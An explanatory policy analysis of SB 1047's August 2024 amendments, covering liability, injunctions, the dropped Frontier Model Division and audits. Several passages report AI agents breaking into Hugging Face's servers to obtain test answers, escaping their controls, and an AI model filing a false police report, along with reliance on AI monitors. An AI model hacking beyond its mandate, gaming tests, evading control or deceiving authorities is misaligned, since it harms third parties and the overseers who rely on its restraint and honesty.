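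This does not defeat the argument, because Anthropic asked only for "reasonable measures" against misuse. A developer that knew its safeguards would fail after publication could still reasonably be blamed for publishing the model. But the comparison shows only who should be responsible, not when the state may intervene. If a developer can train a model before release to refuse harmful requests, it can also show before release that it has done so. The July text would have required something like this.

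The comparison also assumes a human attacker, but no human directed the agents to break into Hugging Face. According to KQED's summary, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Dynamite may be a better comparison for such accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone struck by rubble from nearby blasting can recover damages even if the blaster took reasonable precautions. The law applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil argues that frontier AI development is similar.

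Under strict liability, a court would not have to judge the SSP at all. Anthropic instead chose a reasonable care standard, under which the quality of the SSP matters a great deal.

### What a company can lose

Suppose a company is worth $5 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing $400 billion of harm. The company could spend $1 billion on precautions that would halve the chance to 0.5%. Society would benefit on net, because the precautions would prevent $2 billion in expected harm (0.5% of $400 billion). But the company can lose at most $5 billion, so spending the $1 billion would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion).

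At a company of this size, a precaution that halves the risk is worth taking for society if it costs less than $2 billion, but for the company only if it costs less than $25 million. A richer company has more at stake:

| What the company could lose | Expected liability saved | Would it spend $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $25 million | No |
| $50 billion | $250 million | No |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | Break-even |
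| $400 billion | $2 billion | Yes |

These figures assume that the company pays whenever the catastrophe happens. Under a reasonable care standard, taking the precaution might also excuse the company from paying for the 0.5% risk that remains. The $5 billion company would then save up to $50 million, which is still far too little to justify the precaution.

The problem of limited assets does not apply to every harm the bill covered. A critical harm could be as small as $500 million, which a $5 billion company could pay in full. The participant in the 2024 discussion who raised the problem thought a lot depended on the order of events. Liability for several $1 billion disasters might keep developers careful if those disasters came well before a $400 billion one, but it would do little if the first disaster was far larger than any developer's value.

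Executives have other reasons to be careful. They do not want to kill anyone, and few would be indifferent to the destruction of their company. But these motives existed before SB 1047, and Anthropic still judged private incentives inadequate. The fear of bankruptcy also does not grow with the size of the disaster, because a $5 billion company goes bankrupt whether it causes $10 billion of harm or $400 billion.

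Enforcement before harm avoids the problem. The state could order the company to take the precaution or fine it more than $975 million for failing to, and a $5 billion company could afford either. Nuclear plant operators similarly face penalties for unsafe practices even if no accident follows.

However, the state would have to know that the precaution works. If officials are wrong, the company wastes a fifth of its value on something useless. The arithmetic therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's point about officials' ignorance, but it does undermine the hope that fear of being sued will make a company act on its superior knowledge.

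### Irreversible harm and proof

Damages are supposed to compensate victims, but no amount of money could do that if a catastrophe killed a city's population or caused human extinction. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. If so, nearly all the benefit of liability must come from its effect on behavior before a catastrophe, and that is the effect that limited assets weaken most.

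Anthropic's proposal would have allowed some enforcement before a catastrophe, since it let the state act on an imminent catastrophic risk to public safety. But officials would first have to learn of the danger, and the proposal would also have removed the Frontier Model Division, which was to receive developers' reports, and narrowed whistleblower protections.

Even if a company could pay for the catastrophe, a plaintiff would have to prove what caused it. In the example above, the $1 billion precaution that the company skipped would have halved the risk, so there is exactly a 50% chance that it would have prevented this particular catastrophe. A plaintiff in a civil case usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and 50% falls just short. Anthropic's proposed test was whether a defect in the SSP "materially contributed" to the catastrophe, which a court might interpret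 more favorably to the plaintiff.

The facts could also be hard to establish. An attacker might have used three companies' models and a textbook, or run a downloaded model on a private machine, leaving the developer with no record. The more often a developer can expect to escape liability for such reasons, the less it saves by being careful, so the $25 million in the example is closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure.

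### Insurance and punitive damages

One repair is to make developers buy insurance. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $400 billion, a fair premium would be $4 billion without the precaution and $2 billion with it. Spending $1 billion would cut the premium by $2 billion, so the company would do it. (It might also decide that a premium of even $2 billion was too much and not build the model.)

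This works only if insurers can tell which safety practices reduce the risk and can pay the claim without going bankrupt. A private insurer probably could not cover $400 billion. Governments have sometimes insured risks that private companies would not, but unless the government charged more to insure dangerous models, the developer would again have little reason to be careful.

Compulsory insurance is also only a partial alternative to enforcement before harm, because an insurer would have to inspect the developer's plan and set a premium before anything goes wrong. An insurer may be a better inspector than a state office because its own money is at stake, but it would face the same unsettled science that Anthropic thought would cause regulators to fail.

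Weil proposes to fix this with punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victims' losses. He would use them after a near miss, an accident the company can afford to pay for but that is related to the risk of a catastrophe it could not. The victims' losses would be far too small to reflect that risk, so the court would add a sum for the catastrophe that the accident suggests could have happened.

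Suppose that the model in the example has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, and that the precaution halves this too. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. For the company to bear that cost through near misses alone, the award for each would have to be $40 billion. A company worth $50 billion would then save $2 billion by taking the precaution, which matches the benefit to society, so it would spend the $1 billion. A company worth $5 billion would save only $250 million, which is ten times as much as before but still less than the precaution costs. The effect of punitive damages is therefore also limited by what a company owns, unless near misses are common or the company is insured.

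A legislature would probably also have to change the law, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Judges would have to estimate how closely a modest accident is related to a catastrophe that nobody has seen, and their estimates would vary widely. A company might then decide that spending on lawyers was a safer investment than spending on safeguards. It might also learn to prevent small accidents without much reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

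In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil himself accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. He adds that liability cannot sensibly hold a company responsible when its progress pushes competitors to move faster and take less care.

Even setting these problems aside, legal scholars disagreed about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until meaningful regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued instead that liability directly addresses the central policy problem of frontier AI. He maintained this position in a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for February 27. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes his proposals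 for strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic shared Weil's confidence in liability but asked for none of these measures. In his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two main shortcomings of current American law: a plaintiff must prove negligence, and punitive damages are hard to get. He was highly confident of this diagnosis but called his remedies much more controversial. Anthropic's amendments would have left both shortcomings in place, though they would have given a plaintiff a published plan to cite as useful evidence of negligence. The strongest scholarly case for relying on liability is for a much harsher form of it than Anthropic proposed.

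### California's suit against OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI, a real example of a state suing after an incident. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The attack was serious, but no account of the damage puts it anywhere near SB 1047's $500 million threshold. Anthropic's liability clause, which applied only after a catastrophe, would not have covered it.

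California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, or interference with rights that a whole community shares. Florida's attorney general had taken a different approach a few months earlier, suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The claims in that suit include negligence, gross negligence and strict liability, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

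Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties may be tiny. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, for example by the number of customers OpenAI misled, but the court orders and the surrender of profits look more important.

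The suit partly resembles what Anthropic wanted, because much of it concerns honesty. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and breaking its own internal policies. The state could bring these claims without SB 1047, which suggests that existing law already did part of what Anthropic wanted the bill to do. Published SSPs would have given the state more definite promises to enforce.

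But the suit also challenges how OpenAI tested its models. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, overlooked signs that agents had escaped. Bonta is asking a judge to correct this before something worse happens. The suit responds to one harm in order to prevent a larger one, much as Weil would use near misses, but it seeks court orders instead of enormous damages.

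The investigation also shows how much a state that waits to act depends on the developer for information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). The complaint says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

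OpenAI disputes that it hid its failures. Its spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), said that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The liability clause would have invited this kind of defense, because it measures a company against its competitors. The defense might be a good one, since *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes testimony to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them.

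By early December, the press had reported no ruling in the case, so it is too soon to say whether these general laws can force a developer to test its models more safely. Anthropic has a stake in the answer because four nonprofits invoke the same law against it, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before Bonta's suit. They cite, among other incidents, a false report that one of Anthropic's models submitted to the Philadelphia police.

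## How far did the revised bill give up enforcement before harm?

Attorney General Bonta had to sue OpenAI under general laws that predate modern AI. SB 1047 would have given his office a law written for such cases. In August 2024 the legislature rewrote the bill's section 22606, which set out what the state could win in court. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) gave the common account of the change, which was that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe but could ask a company to stop a dangerous operation.

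The enrolled text, which both houses passed in late August, still let the Attorney General sue over any violation at any time. The legislature changed the remedies, and one change let the state act before harm in a way the July text did not allow.

### Fines and injunctions trade places

Under the July text, as LegiScan reproduces it, the state could seek fines without showing harm. The maximum fine was 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. The state could seek an injunction only after harm had occurred or when the risk was imminent. The same limit applied to declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires without ordering anyone to act.

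The enrolled text moved this condition from injunctions to fines. The percentages stayed the same, but a developer would pay only for a violation that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent risk. Injunctions and declarations no longer had any condition.

A fine required far less harm than a catastrophe. The clause set no minimum for property damage, so one injury or a modest theft would have been enough. But the state would have had to prove more about causes than under the July text, which allowed an injunction only if the model had done the harm. The enrolled text allowed a fine only if the violation had caused the harm, so a prosecutor would have needed to connect, say, a skipped test to an injury.

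The revised bill still allowed some fines where no harm had occurred. Companies that retaliated against whistleblowers could face penalties under the Labor Code, and operators of computing clusters could be fined $50,000 for failing to check a customer, and more for repeated violations. Because SB 1047 left other laws in place, a developer that lied about its SSP might also have faced penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta later used against OpenAI.

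Anthropic's July letter had proposed one short list of grounds for any enforcement before harm, including a missing SSP. On fines, the legislature gave up more than Anthropic had asked. A developer that refused to write any SSP would have owed no fine under the 10% clause until its refusal caused harm or an imminent risk. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Guide to SB 1047* asked whether such a developer could be sued at all, and was told that it would be violating the statute and that the state could seek an injunction.

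The legislature limited injunctions much less than Anthropic wanted. The Attorney General could seek one over any part of the revised bill, including the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol (SSP), and Anthropic was still worried about this power in August.

Both texts also let a court grant any other relief it thought appropriate, which could in theory undo either condition. Under the July text, a prosecutor might have used this clause to seek an order to fix an SSP, because the harm condition covered only relief "under this paragraph", meaning the paragraph on injunctions. Under the enrolled text, a prosecutor might have used it to seek a payment that worked as a fine but wasn't called one. Neither argument looks strong, since courts are reluctant to read a general clause so broadly that a specific limit next to it becomes pointless. The July argument is better because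 the wording gives it some support.

### How hard would an injunction have been to get?

Nathan Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he described the change to injunctions as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law. He wrote that courts under that law grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar is "high but reachable when truly necessary".

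This is a fair description of many private lawsuits, but the state probably has to show less when it sues under a statute that provides for injunctions. The leading case is *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a hazardous-waste company and a county disputed a zoning ordinance. The California Supreme Court considered what test applies when a government seeks a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial is over, under an ordinance that specifically provides for one.

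In a passage quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the court reasoned that a legislature that prohibits an activity has already decided that the activity is against the public interest. If the legislature also authorizes injunctions, it has decided that violations will significantly harm the public, and a judge does not need to decide this again.

Under the resulting test, as the law firm Severson summarizes it, the government must show a reasonable probability that it will win the case. The court then presumes that the harm to the public from the violation outweighs the harm to the defendant from an injunction. To overcome the presumption, the defendant must show that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

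SB 1047 authorized injunctions, so this test would probably have applied to it. The presumption in *IT Corp.* comes from the authorization itself, so a developer may not have gained much by pointing out that SB 1047 lacked a clause found in some other California statutes. California Health & Safety Code Section 43017, for instance, lets a state board seek injunctions without alleging irreparable damage. For a final injunction after trial, the grounds in the California Code include cases where money would not be adequate relief, which would easily cover a serious risk of mass casualties.

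An order to rewrite an SSP would have faced a further obstacle because it would require the company to do something rather than stop doing something. Courts look especially closely at preliminary orders of that kind when they change the existing state of affairs. However, Severson reports a decision that applies the presumption in favor of the government even to such orders.

The state's larger difficulty would have been showing that it would probably win. That is easy if a developer has published no SSP, but much harder if the developer has published a plausible one and the dispute is about whether its tests are good enough, since nobody has settled what good tests are.

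### Reasonable care and the four factors

The legislature also changed what the state would have to prove about an SSP, from a lack of reasonable assurance to a lack of reasonable care. Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new standard more relaxed and emphasized that it weighs a precaution's cost against its benefit.

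Under the revised bill, a developer that tested as thoroughly as its careful competitors but still could not rule out a danger would have had a good defense of its SSP. It might still have been unable to release the model, because the bill kept its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that ban did not mention reasonable care.

The legislature narrowed this ban by applying it only if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will" cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, where the July text had "can" and "enable". It also widened the ban to cover use inside the company, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The July text had mentioned only commercial and public use.

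Dean Ball of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, thought the new standard was still far too vague. In *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, a debate with Calvin on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he imagined an ambitious prosecutor suing after a cyberattack. Investigators would know that the attacker used a particular model, but not what the attacker asked it or how much it helped. One judge would have to decide what counts as materially enabling the attack, and a bad ruling would become the national standard. Calvin agreed that the standard was vague, which he called both a bug and a feature, but replied that single cases have always been able to have large effects in negligence law.

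Ball and Calvin also disagreed about whether the standard was an existing duty. Ball argued that suing software makers for negligence is difficult, partly because their licenses disclaim liability, and that courts might have treated AI developers the same way. SB 1047 would have removed that uncertainty, to the developers' disadvantage. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Calvin answered that a disclaimer binds the person who accepts the license, not a stranger harmed by the software. His answer is good on waivers, but it does not settle how courts would treat AI, and Ball was right that the bill would have made the duty more certain.

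To make the standard less vague, the enrolled text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. It called them "relevant but not conclusive":

1. the quality of the developer's SSP;
2. how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
3. how the SSP and its implementation compared with those of other companies whose models were about as powerful;
4. how well and how rigorously the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

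Anthropic had asked for something very similar, but the idea was already in the bill. The July text directed the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that took the rigor and quality of an SSP into account, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore. An earlier draft had included the comparison with other developers' SSPs in nearly the same words. The August change put these considerations into the statute, so courts could not ignore them.

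The list also went beyond Anthropic's request. Anthropic wanted the quality of an SSP to count once a catastrophe had occurred, but the enrolled text applied the four factors whenever a court had to decide whether a developer had met its duty of reasonable care under the bill, including in a suit for an injunction before any harm. The Attorney General could therefore have used a clause meant to support deterrence to argue, before any harm occurred, that an SSP was inadequate.

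Ball had the opposite complaint. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that Anthropic's version, as he read it, would have based liability entirely or largely on a developer's SSP. A developer would have been liable if its model caused a critical harm and its SSP was weaker than those of its peers. In the final bill, the SSP was only one of many factors a court could consider. He feared that this would effectively create strict liability, especially for developers of open models.

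Ball acknowledged that others disputed his reading, and Anthropic's letter supports both sides. In its general framework, Anthropic wrote that a developer should share liability if its SSP fell short in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, which is close to Ball's version. But the amendment Anthropic requested would have made the quality of the SSP "a factor" in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care, and the legislature adopted that almost exactly. If anything, the legislature gave the SSP more weight than Anthropic's wording required, since three of the four factors concern it.

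Calling this strict liability is also an exaggeration, because under strict liability a court would not consider whether the developer took care. Ball's underlying worry is more reasonable. "Not conclusive" meant that a company with the best SSP in the industry could still lose in court. A rule that protected good SSPs would have given developers a stronger reason to write them, but it would also have shielded the whole industry from liability if even the best plan was inadequate.

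### Was the content of an SSP ever up to the company?

Anthropic's July request would have let each company decide what its SSP contained. In August, Anthropic told the governor that the bill required companies to adopt "some SSP (whose details are up to them)". Companies could set the details, but both versions of the bill prescribed what the plan had to cover and the standard it had to meet.

| | July text | Enrolled text |
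|---|---|---|
| Overall standard | Following the plan provides reasonable assurance against producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Carrying out the plan's protections and procedures would satisfy the duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model |
| Testing | Specific tests, and the results that would be sufficient for reasonable assurance | A testing procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk |
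| Detail for outsiders to replicate the tests | In the plan, before training | In records of the tests and their results, before release or other use |
| Risks from modifying the model after training | Detailed description of how the tests assess them | The same |
| Compliance requirements that an outsider can check | Required | Required |
| Conditions for a shutdown, and procedure for changing the plan | Required | Required |

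The revised bill changed the testing rules substantially. A developer no longer had to decide before a training run exactly which tests it would use and which results would be good enough. Calvin defended this by arguing that testing can be iterative, as did Anthropic. But the change meant a developer could choose its passing score after seeing how the model did. Replicable records would let outsiders notice this, but the July text would have made it harder for a developer to do.

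Mowshowitz jokes that under the bill's definition of an SSP alone, Meta could submit a plan to laugh at safety and security, as long as the plan also required Meta to follow it. That plan would meet the definition but lack the contents required by the bill's next section. If the legislature had let companies decide the contents, as Anthropic asked, the state could not have objected to the plan before harm occurred unless the exception for imminent catastrophic risk applied.

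### One model under both texts

Suppose a developer spends just over $100 million on computing to train a model. The developer's SSP includes tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks, but none for biological weapons, which all its competitors test for. It releases the model in 2026, and nothing has gone wrong so far.

Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued immediately, arguing that the SSP did not provide reasonable assurance. The court could have fined the developer about $10 million, and about $30 million for a later violation. It could not have ordered the developer to add the missing tests or withdraw the model unless the danger was imminent.

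Under the enrolled text, the court could not have imposed the fine unless the violation amounted to an imminent risk. But it could have ordered the developer to write a better SSP and run the tests, and perhaps to withdraw the model until it did. A developer that disobeyed would have been in contempt of court. The state's best evidence would probably have been the comparison with competitors.

The developer might not prefer the second outcome. If the model earns $5 million a month, a three-month delay costs more than the maximum first fine. The fine was also too small to change much in the earlier example, where a $5 billion company would willingly spend $1 billion on a precaution only if it faced a penalty of more than $975 million. A first fine, capped at 10% of computing costs, reaches that size only for a model that cost almost $10 billion to train. A court could have ordered the precaution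 whatever the model cost, if the judge agreed that reasonable care required it.

Now suppose that an attacker uses the model to make a biological weapon, and thousands of people die. The remedies are then much the same under both texts:

| | July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine before harm | About $10 million | None, unless the risk is imminent |
| Order to fix the SSP before harm | None, unless the risk is imminent | Available |
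| Fine after the attack | About $10 million | About $10 million, if the violation caused the deaths |
| Damages after the attack | Available, including punitive damages | The same |
| Court orders after the attack | Available, including deletion by name | Available, with no particular order named |

The fine hardly matters here, because damages for thousands of deaths would be many times larger. In court, the state would argue that a careful developer would have run the missing tests, as every competitor did. The developer might reply that the tests would have found nothing, or that the attacker could have managed without the model. The enrolled text made the second reply somewhat stronger by requiring that the model had "materially" enabled the harm. Under either text, victims could also have brought their own negligence suits, using the SSP as evidence. The enrolled text would have made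 that easier by requiring developers to publish the SSP with redactions.

### Perjury and deletion

Anthropic got the change it requested on perjury. The enrolled bill replaced the sworn certificate of compliance with an unsworn statement to the Attorney General, still signed by an officer of the same rank.

Opponents had emphasized the perjury clause. Silicon Republic quotes a letter from the startup investor Y Combinator, signed by more than 100 startups, which claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Calvin pointed out to 80,000 Hours that perjury requires an intentional lie, not just a mistake. He also noted in his overview that existing law on false documents would apply to the new statements. An officer who knowingly lied to the state would therefore still have faced legal risk. The amendment removed a word that had alarmed opponents, but probably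 did little to change how an honest officer would behave.

The July text named three orders that a court could make once the bill's harm condition was met: to modify a model, shut it down fully, or delete it. The legislature removed these examples and did not add "full securing", Anthropic's alternative to deletion, so the enrolled text allowed injunctive relief in general terms.

Calvin said the revised bill no longer explicitly named shutdown or deletion. But nothing in the enrolled text prevented a judge from ordering either one, even before any harm had occurred. The July text allowed such orders before harm only if the risk was imminent. On paper, then, Anthropic's models were in some ways less protected than under the July text.

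A judge would have been unlikely to start with deletion. Under the *IT Corp.* test, a defendant can overcome the presumption in the state's favor by showing grave or irreparable harm, and permanently losing a model that cost $100 million to train is a good example of such harm. Anthropic could have repeated to the judge the argument it made to the legislature, and proposed an order to fully secure the model as a less drastic alternative. Its amendment would have settled the matter in advance, so that it didn't have to win that argument in court.

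### A weaker bill, or a better one?

Mowshowitz supported the bill but was more open than Calvin about what the amendments gave up. He wrote that the compromises weakened its protections somewhat, and that it was "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after large harms when those harms might be catastrophic. He thought direct enforcement had become much harder, especially early enough to prevent harm. An injunction was still possible in a dire enough situation, he thought, but the bar was high.

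He backed the result because he had come to see SB 1047 as mainly a transparency bill. Companies would have to publish their SSPs and test results, and outsiders could find weaknesses and press for changes. He thought the amendments had reduced the bill's drawbacks much more than its benefits. He would have preferred a stronger bill but did not expect to get one.

Calvin presented the same changes as an improvement. He wrote that limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent risk addressed the fear of premature enforcement while still protecting public safety. He told 80,000 Hours that liability suits a field where nobody knows how large the risks are, because a company pays nothing if the harms never occur. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that the bill would impose costs even if the risks turned out not to be real. Calvin replied that testing costs little compared with training,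 and likened it to insuring a house that will probably not burn down.

That comparison supports requiring the tests, but not giving up the state's power to fine a company that skips them. Mowshowitz is more convincing on this point. A developer deciding whether to break the rules in 2026 would have known that the worst likely result, if nothing went wrong, was an order to comply. The July fines were small for a company of that size, but they would at least have made a violation cost money even if the developer fixed it as soon as the state noticed.

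Both probably underestimated how easily the state could get an injunction. They assumed it would have to meet a high bar, but *IT Corp.* suggests a lower one for clear violations. Under the July text, a court could not have ordered a developer to improve a bad SSP until someone was hurt or about to be. The enrolled text corrected this, although neither Anthropic nor the bill's other critics had asked for the change.

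The new power would have been useful only if the Attorney General's office knew when to use it. The office could have demanded an unredacted copy of any SSP and would have received summaries of the risks from developers. But judging whether a procedure for testing biological weapons risk is careless takes technical expertise, and the July text had assigned the Frontier Model Division to advise the Attorney General on possible violations.

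## Was the new state agency dropped?

In the enrolled text, no office was responsible for giving the Attorney General that advice. Anthropic had asked the legislature to eliminate the Frontier Model Division (FMD), arguing that officials with no experience building frontier models would probably regulate them badly. The legislature did so, but it gave the FMD's main rule-writing powers to the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) and kept the Board of Frontier Models to approve the rules GovOps wrote. Dean Ball concluded in Hyperdimensional that the FMD "still exists in all but name".

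The powers moved only within GovOps, since the FMD would have been one of its divisions. Whether Ball was right depends on how much of the FMD's work moved with them.

### The twelve duties

The July text, in LegiScan's copy, gave the FMD twelve numbered duties. The enrolled text kept only a few of them:

| FMD's duty in the July text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| 1. Review developers' yearly certificates and publish a summary of the findings | Gone; statements go to the Attorney General, who need not summarize them |
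| 2. Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Gone |
| 3. Issue safety guidance and standards, and guidance on how to conduct audits | GovOps issues safety guidance and writes binding rules for auditors |
| 4. Publish anonymized reports of safety incidents | Gone; reports go to the Attorney General, who need not publish them |
| 5. Issue guidance on which AI events could amount to a state of emergency | Gone |
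| 6. Appoint a committee to advise the governor on declaring one | Gone |
| 7. Appoint a committee on open-source AI | Gone |
| 8. Charge fees to cover its costs | Gone |
| 9. Propose model jury instructions | Gone; the bill itself lists four factors for courts |
| 10. Reset the operation counts that define a covered model every year | GovOps does this |
| 11. Review its guidance every two years | GovOps issues guidance every year |
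| 12. Publish the inflation-adjusted dollar thresholds | Gone, though the thresholds still rise with inflation |

GovOps inherited three jobs from the FMD: resetting the operation counts, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. Calvin called these the FMD's most important. That is fair for making new rules, but the duties that were dropped mattered more for detecting violations. The FMD would have read every certificate and reported anything suspicious to the Attorney General. Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General's office would have received much the same information, but it would have had no duty to review it and no specialists assigned to help.

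The industry would also have lost a way to learn from accidents. Under the July text, a developer whose model had escaped its controls would have reported it to the FMD, which would have published an anonymized account. Competitors might never have heard about the incident under the enrolled text. This is at odds with Anthropic's hope that best practices would emerge from experience, although competitors could still have read each other's redacted SSPs.

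Removing the specialist office and its funding, while leaving much of the rule-writing in place, probably worsened the lack of expertise that Anthropic had complained about. The FMD could have charged developers fees to cover the reasonable cost of its work, though it could have spent the money only if the legislature appropriated it. GovOps got yearly tasks but no fees, and fines would have gone to a fund for the Attorney General's law enforcement. GovOps would have had to find money elsewhere in the state budget to pay people who understood frontier models well enough to write good rules.

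The FMD's emergency duties were removed with the rest of its section. The governor's emergency powers did not depend on those duties, so the state would have lost only a planning list of events likely to justify declaring an emergency and orders the governor might then give.

### A larger Board

The Board of Frontier Models was already in the July text, where it had five members and directly supervised the FMD. The enrolled text enlarged it to nine:

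- The governor would appoint five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI.
- The Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members of its choice.

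No regulation or guidance from GovOps could take effect until the Board approved it. This gave the Board a veto over all three powers GovOps had inherited, including any decision to loosen the rules.

The legislature also added independence rules, apparently on August 22, judging by the renumbered Board seats in that day's version as reproduced by the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. Members could not take instructions from anyone or hold a financial interest in an entity "subject to regulation by the board". The Board would not have regulated developers directly, but the phrase presumably covered them. If so, an Anthropic employee with shares in the company could not have taken the industry seat. It would have had to go to someone from a firm too small for the bill to cover, or to someone who had sold their holdings.

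These rules protected the Board better from industry capture than from political pressure, which worried both Ball and Anthropic. The governor appointed a majority of the Board, and members served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. A governor could not tell a member how to vote but could dismiss an appointee for voting the wrong way.

### Could GovOps lower the threshold?

Anthropic had asked that GovOps be allowed only to raise the threshold for covered models. The enrolled text instead required GovOps to update the operation counts by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and allowed it to raise or lower them. If GovOps missed the deadline, the original counts would stay in force.

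For new models, this difference matters less than it seems. A new model still had to cost more than $100 million to train, and GovOps could not change that figure. Lowering the operation count would therefore bring in a model only if it cost more than $100 million despite using fewer than 10^26 operations. Whether such models exist depends on the price of computing:

| Price of 10^18 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | New models covered if GovOps cuts the count from 10^26 to 10^25 |
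|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5 × 10^25 | Those between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations |
| $1 | 10^26 | None |
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | None |

Computing usually gets cheaper, so the power to lower the computing threshold would probably have become useless over time, but the power to raise it would still have mattered. At $1 per 10^18 operations, a threshold of 10^27 operations would have exempted every new model that cost less than $1 billion.

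Fine-tuning was different because the July text set no minimum cost for a fine-tune. The FMD could therefore have lowered that threshold to 10^24 operations, or $1 million of computing at the same price, which could have made a modest startup a "developer" with all the bill's duties. In August the legislature added a floor of $10 million, which, as Calvin pointed out, no agency could change. GovOps could still have widened the law by lowering the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 operations to 10^25, which would have covered fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million. Anthropic had asked for there to be no such power.

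A small wording change also pointed toward wider coverage. The FMD was supposed to aim the thresholds at the models posing the "greatest risk" of critical harm, while GovOps was to aim them at models posing "significant risk". An agency following the new wording would have had less reason to exempt a model merely because others were more dangerous.

### Audits two years earlier

The rules for outside audits changed twice in two months. Under the passages deleted in LegiScan's July text, the Frontier Model Division (FMD) would have accredited auditors for three years at a time, and developers would have needed a certificate of compliance from one of them starting in 2028. The July amendments dropped accreditation and instead required developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor would follow best practices, and the FMD would offer guidance on them.

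The rules became much stricter in August. The enrolled text, hosted on DocumentCloud, moved the first audits to 2026 and required GovOps to write binding regulations for auditors. It also required developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report and give the Attorney General access to the full version on request. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules could be fined up to $10 million for a set of related violations.

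The date almost certainly changed in the first of the two August rewrites. According to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, the Appropriations Committee approved the bill with amendments by 11 votes to 3 on August 15, and the Assembly adopted those amendments on August 19 and amended the bill again on August 22. LegiPlex's copy of the August 22 version runs deleted text together with new text, so the Board's seats have both their old and new numbers. If the date had changed that day, the audit clause should include both 2028 and 2026, but it includes only 2026.

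It is unclear who asked for the change. Anthropic's July letter made no request about audits. Calvin's overview of the August 15 amendments covers the binding rules and the penalties for auditors but omits the date. But it suggests a motive. Developers would now publish redacted SSPs, and Calvin expected auditors to help ensure that companies did not redact too much. Waiting until 2028 made little sense if auditors were to do that job.

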